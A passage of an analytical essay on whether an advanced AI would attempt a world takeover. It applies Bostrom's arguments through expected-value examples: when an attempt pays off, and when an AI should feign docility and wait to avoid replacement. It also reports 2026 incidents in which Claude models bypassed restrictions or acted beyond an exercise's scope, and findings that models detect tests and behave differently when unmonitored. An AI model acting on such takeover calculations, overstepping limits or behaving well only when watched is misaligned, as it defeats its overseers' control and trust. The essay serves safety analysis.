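Suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure, and that taking over the world's computers would let it check again and become 99.99 percent sure. If people would melt down the paperclips after a failed attempt, the agent gains from trying only if the chance of failure is below about 0.09 percent. Limited goals therefore make an agent extremely cautious, but they stop restraining it once a takeover is almost certain to work. A small penalty for disturbing the rest of the world would help more, since it could outweigh this tiny gain even if the takeover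 had no risk of failing.

### Could developers train an AI to accept limits?

Developers could also train an AI to accept human control whatever its other goals are. That training would matter even if the AI meant well. In his 2005 paper on singletons, Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice in daily life, because it did little more than guarantee their security. An AI that sincerely wanted to prevent wars might decide to become such a guardian, much as Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war to create a world government. If the AI was wrong about what people needed, there would be no other state to overtake it, intervene or take in refugees, as there can be when a single country goes bad.

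Good intentions therefore do not guarantee restraint. The AI would need a separate commitment to leaving people in charge. Relying on training to instill it assumes that the commitment would hold in unfamiliar situations, and that the AI would not redescribe its actions to fit the rules, as American officials did when they called a first strike "retaliation".

### Would uncertainty stop it?

Bostrom thinks people are reluctant to take drastic, irreversible action because revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might foresee the consequences of such action more clearly, but it would still lack information that intelligence alone can't provide, such as whether an attack that nobody can rehearse would work.

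Uncertainty about success is also a reason to delay a takeover attempt without giving up on it. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over today and expects a 50 percent chance next year if it is still running. If there is a 20 percent chance that its developers will have replaced it by then, waiting gives it a 40 percent chance of success. It would do better to cooperate for now, and Bostrom thinks an AI with such a plan might pretend to be docile. If the chance of replacement is 90 percent, waiting gives it a 5 percent chance, and it would do better to try at once.

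An American official who wanted a war in 1948 had good reason to wait. An AI could have good reason either to wait or to act soon, depending on how quickly its developers replace their models.

### Rival AI systems

A single AI could not dominate the world if others were about as powerful. Pimpale expects systems like today's language models to take months or years to go from human level to superintelligence, which would allow several projects to advance together.

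The gap could still become decisive if progress speeds up. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence three months before its rival's AI reached the point of doing most of the work of improving itself.

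The AI systems would also have to restrain each other. In a 2007 talk, transcribed by a reader of Grace's post, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a kind of constitution for humans and AIs. People would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, but other AIs could do it, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. The proposal assumes that the AIs would not do better by joining forces against people. A balance of power between AIs would protect humans only if some of the AIs sided with humans or needed them.

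A dominant AI would not have to destroy its rivals either. Another reader pointed out that it could leave them alone as long as none became too strong. Enforcing such a limit would have been much harder for the United States, which could not even find the Soviet atomic plants.

### Is trade better than conquest?

The inventor of a useful technology normally gains more by selling it than by keeping it to try to gain power. Grace gives the example of writing, which a lone inventor should not have hoarded, even though hoarding it might have looked like a good way to get ahead. In a guest section of her post, Paul Christiano argued that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it because its value grows with the number of people using it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the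 world.

That was in 2014. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase. One reader objected that an AI would not have to outproduce the world if it could steal from it or control its armies. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm plunder theirs.

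Whether trade is better depends on the odds. An AI prefers to trade if

its share from trade > chance of a successful takeover × value of the world − cost of trying

Suppose the world is worth 100 to the AI, trade would bring it 30, and a takeover attempt would use up 10. The AI should then trade if its chance of success is below 40 percent. At 90 percent, an attempt is worth 80 on average, compared with 30 from trade. The argument from trade is therefore strong only while people can defend themselves. It also depends on both sides keeping the bargain. If the AI expects people to confiscate its earnings or shut it down, or people expect the AI to turn on them when it is stronger, they face the same commitment problem as the United States and the Soviet Union.

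Grace's readers also discussed the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, where small forces took over empires they might have traded with. Critics objected that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. Helping the Spaniards did not secure their local allies a good position afterwards.

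### What models did in 2026

Developers are trying to give AI systems the kind of restraint that Bostrom thought an AI might lack. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks for models that use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation but remain faithful to "human intent and oversight".

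In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes a new section that requires models to support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. Models must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. They should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a test. Mowshowitz calls the Spec's principles deontological, meaning they are rules about how to act. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI is trying to build an agent that doesn't simply maximize. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

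Anthropic has published several accounts of its Claude models breaking limits. One of them, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes cases in which models worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the outside world.

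Some earlier incidents were worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise's scope that affected real people and organizations. In September, after studying four other incidents, Anthropic reported that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight.

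These incidents are weak evidence that the models want power. A system hiding a plan to take over would be unlikely to risk exposure to avoid a fee. But the incidents do count against the hope that training can reliably make an AI respect limits, since the models broke limits to complete quite small tasks. The biased reasoning is also a bad sign, because a rule against seizing power is of little use if the AI can persuade itself that the rule does not apply.

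Models have also shown a few signs of motives beyond the task. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describe models acting on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. This is still very far from a bid for control, but it means nobody can assume a model's only aim is to do its job.

### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

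AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. AISI found in December 2026 that they often suspect a test, and OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognize one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that warning, found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. Models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

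Passing safety tests is much weaker evidence of restraint if a model can recognize the tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to be restrained or opportunistic. A restrained model passes 99 percent of safety tests, while an opportunistic one misbehaves half the time when it thinks nobody is watching. If the opportunistic model cannot recognize tests, then after ten passes in a row the odds that the model is restrained are more than 900 to 1. If it recognizes most tests and passes 95 percent of them, the odds after ten passes are only 1.5 to 1, which means the chance that the model is restrained has risen from 50 to 60 percent.

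The evidence would be limited even if no model ever faked anything. A weak system that tried to seize power would fail, so cooperating would usually serve its goals better, whatever they were. Its good behaviour could come from its values or from its weakness, and only a change in its power would show which. Patell and Guest's power-shift problem for states is more extreme here, because no AI has ever been in a dominant position, whereas Truman at least held a weapon nobody else had. A model might also behave well in every situation its training covered but have no settled response to one in which people could no longer stop it.

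Researchers can study an AI in some ways that historians cannot study Truman. They can run it through the same situation thousands of times, change one piece of evidence and see whether its actions change. They can also examine its internal activity for signs that its reasoning differs from what it writes. Anthropic used both methods on the September incidents and found that one model's statements about being in a simulation were a poor guide to its behaviour. But Anthropic also says that building tests that represent how a system will behave in actual use is an open research problem. Testing a dominant AI would be harder still, because giving it real dominance would mean taking the risk that researchers wanted to measure, and a model might recognise that simulated dominance was not real.

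It would be safer if no AI system ever got such a lead. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If the limits worked, nobody would have to rely on an AI's restraint. But every leading developer would have to accept them, and each would want proof that the others were complying.
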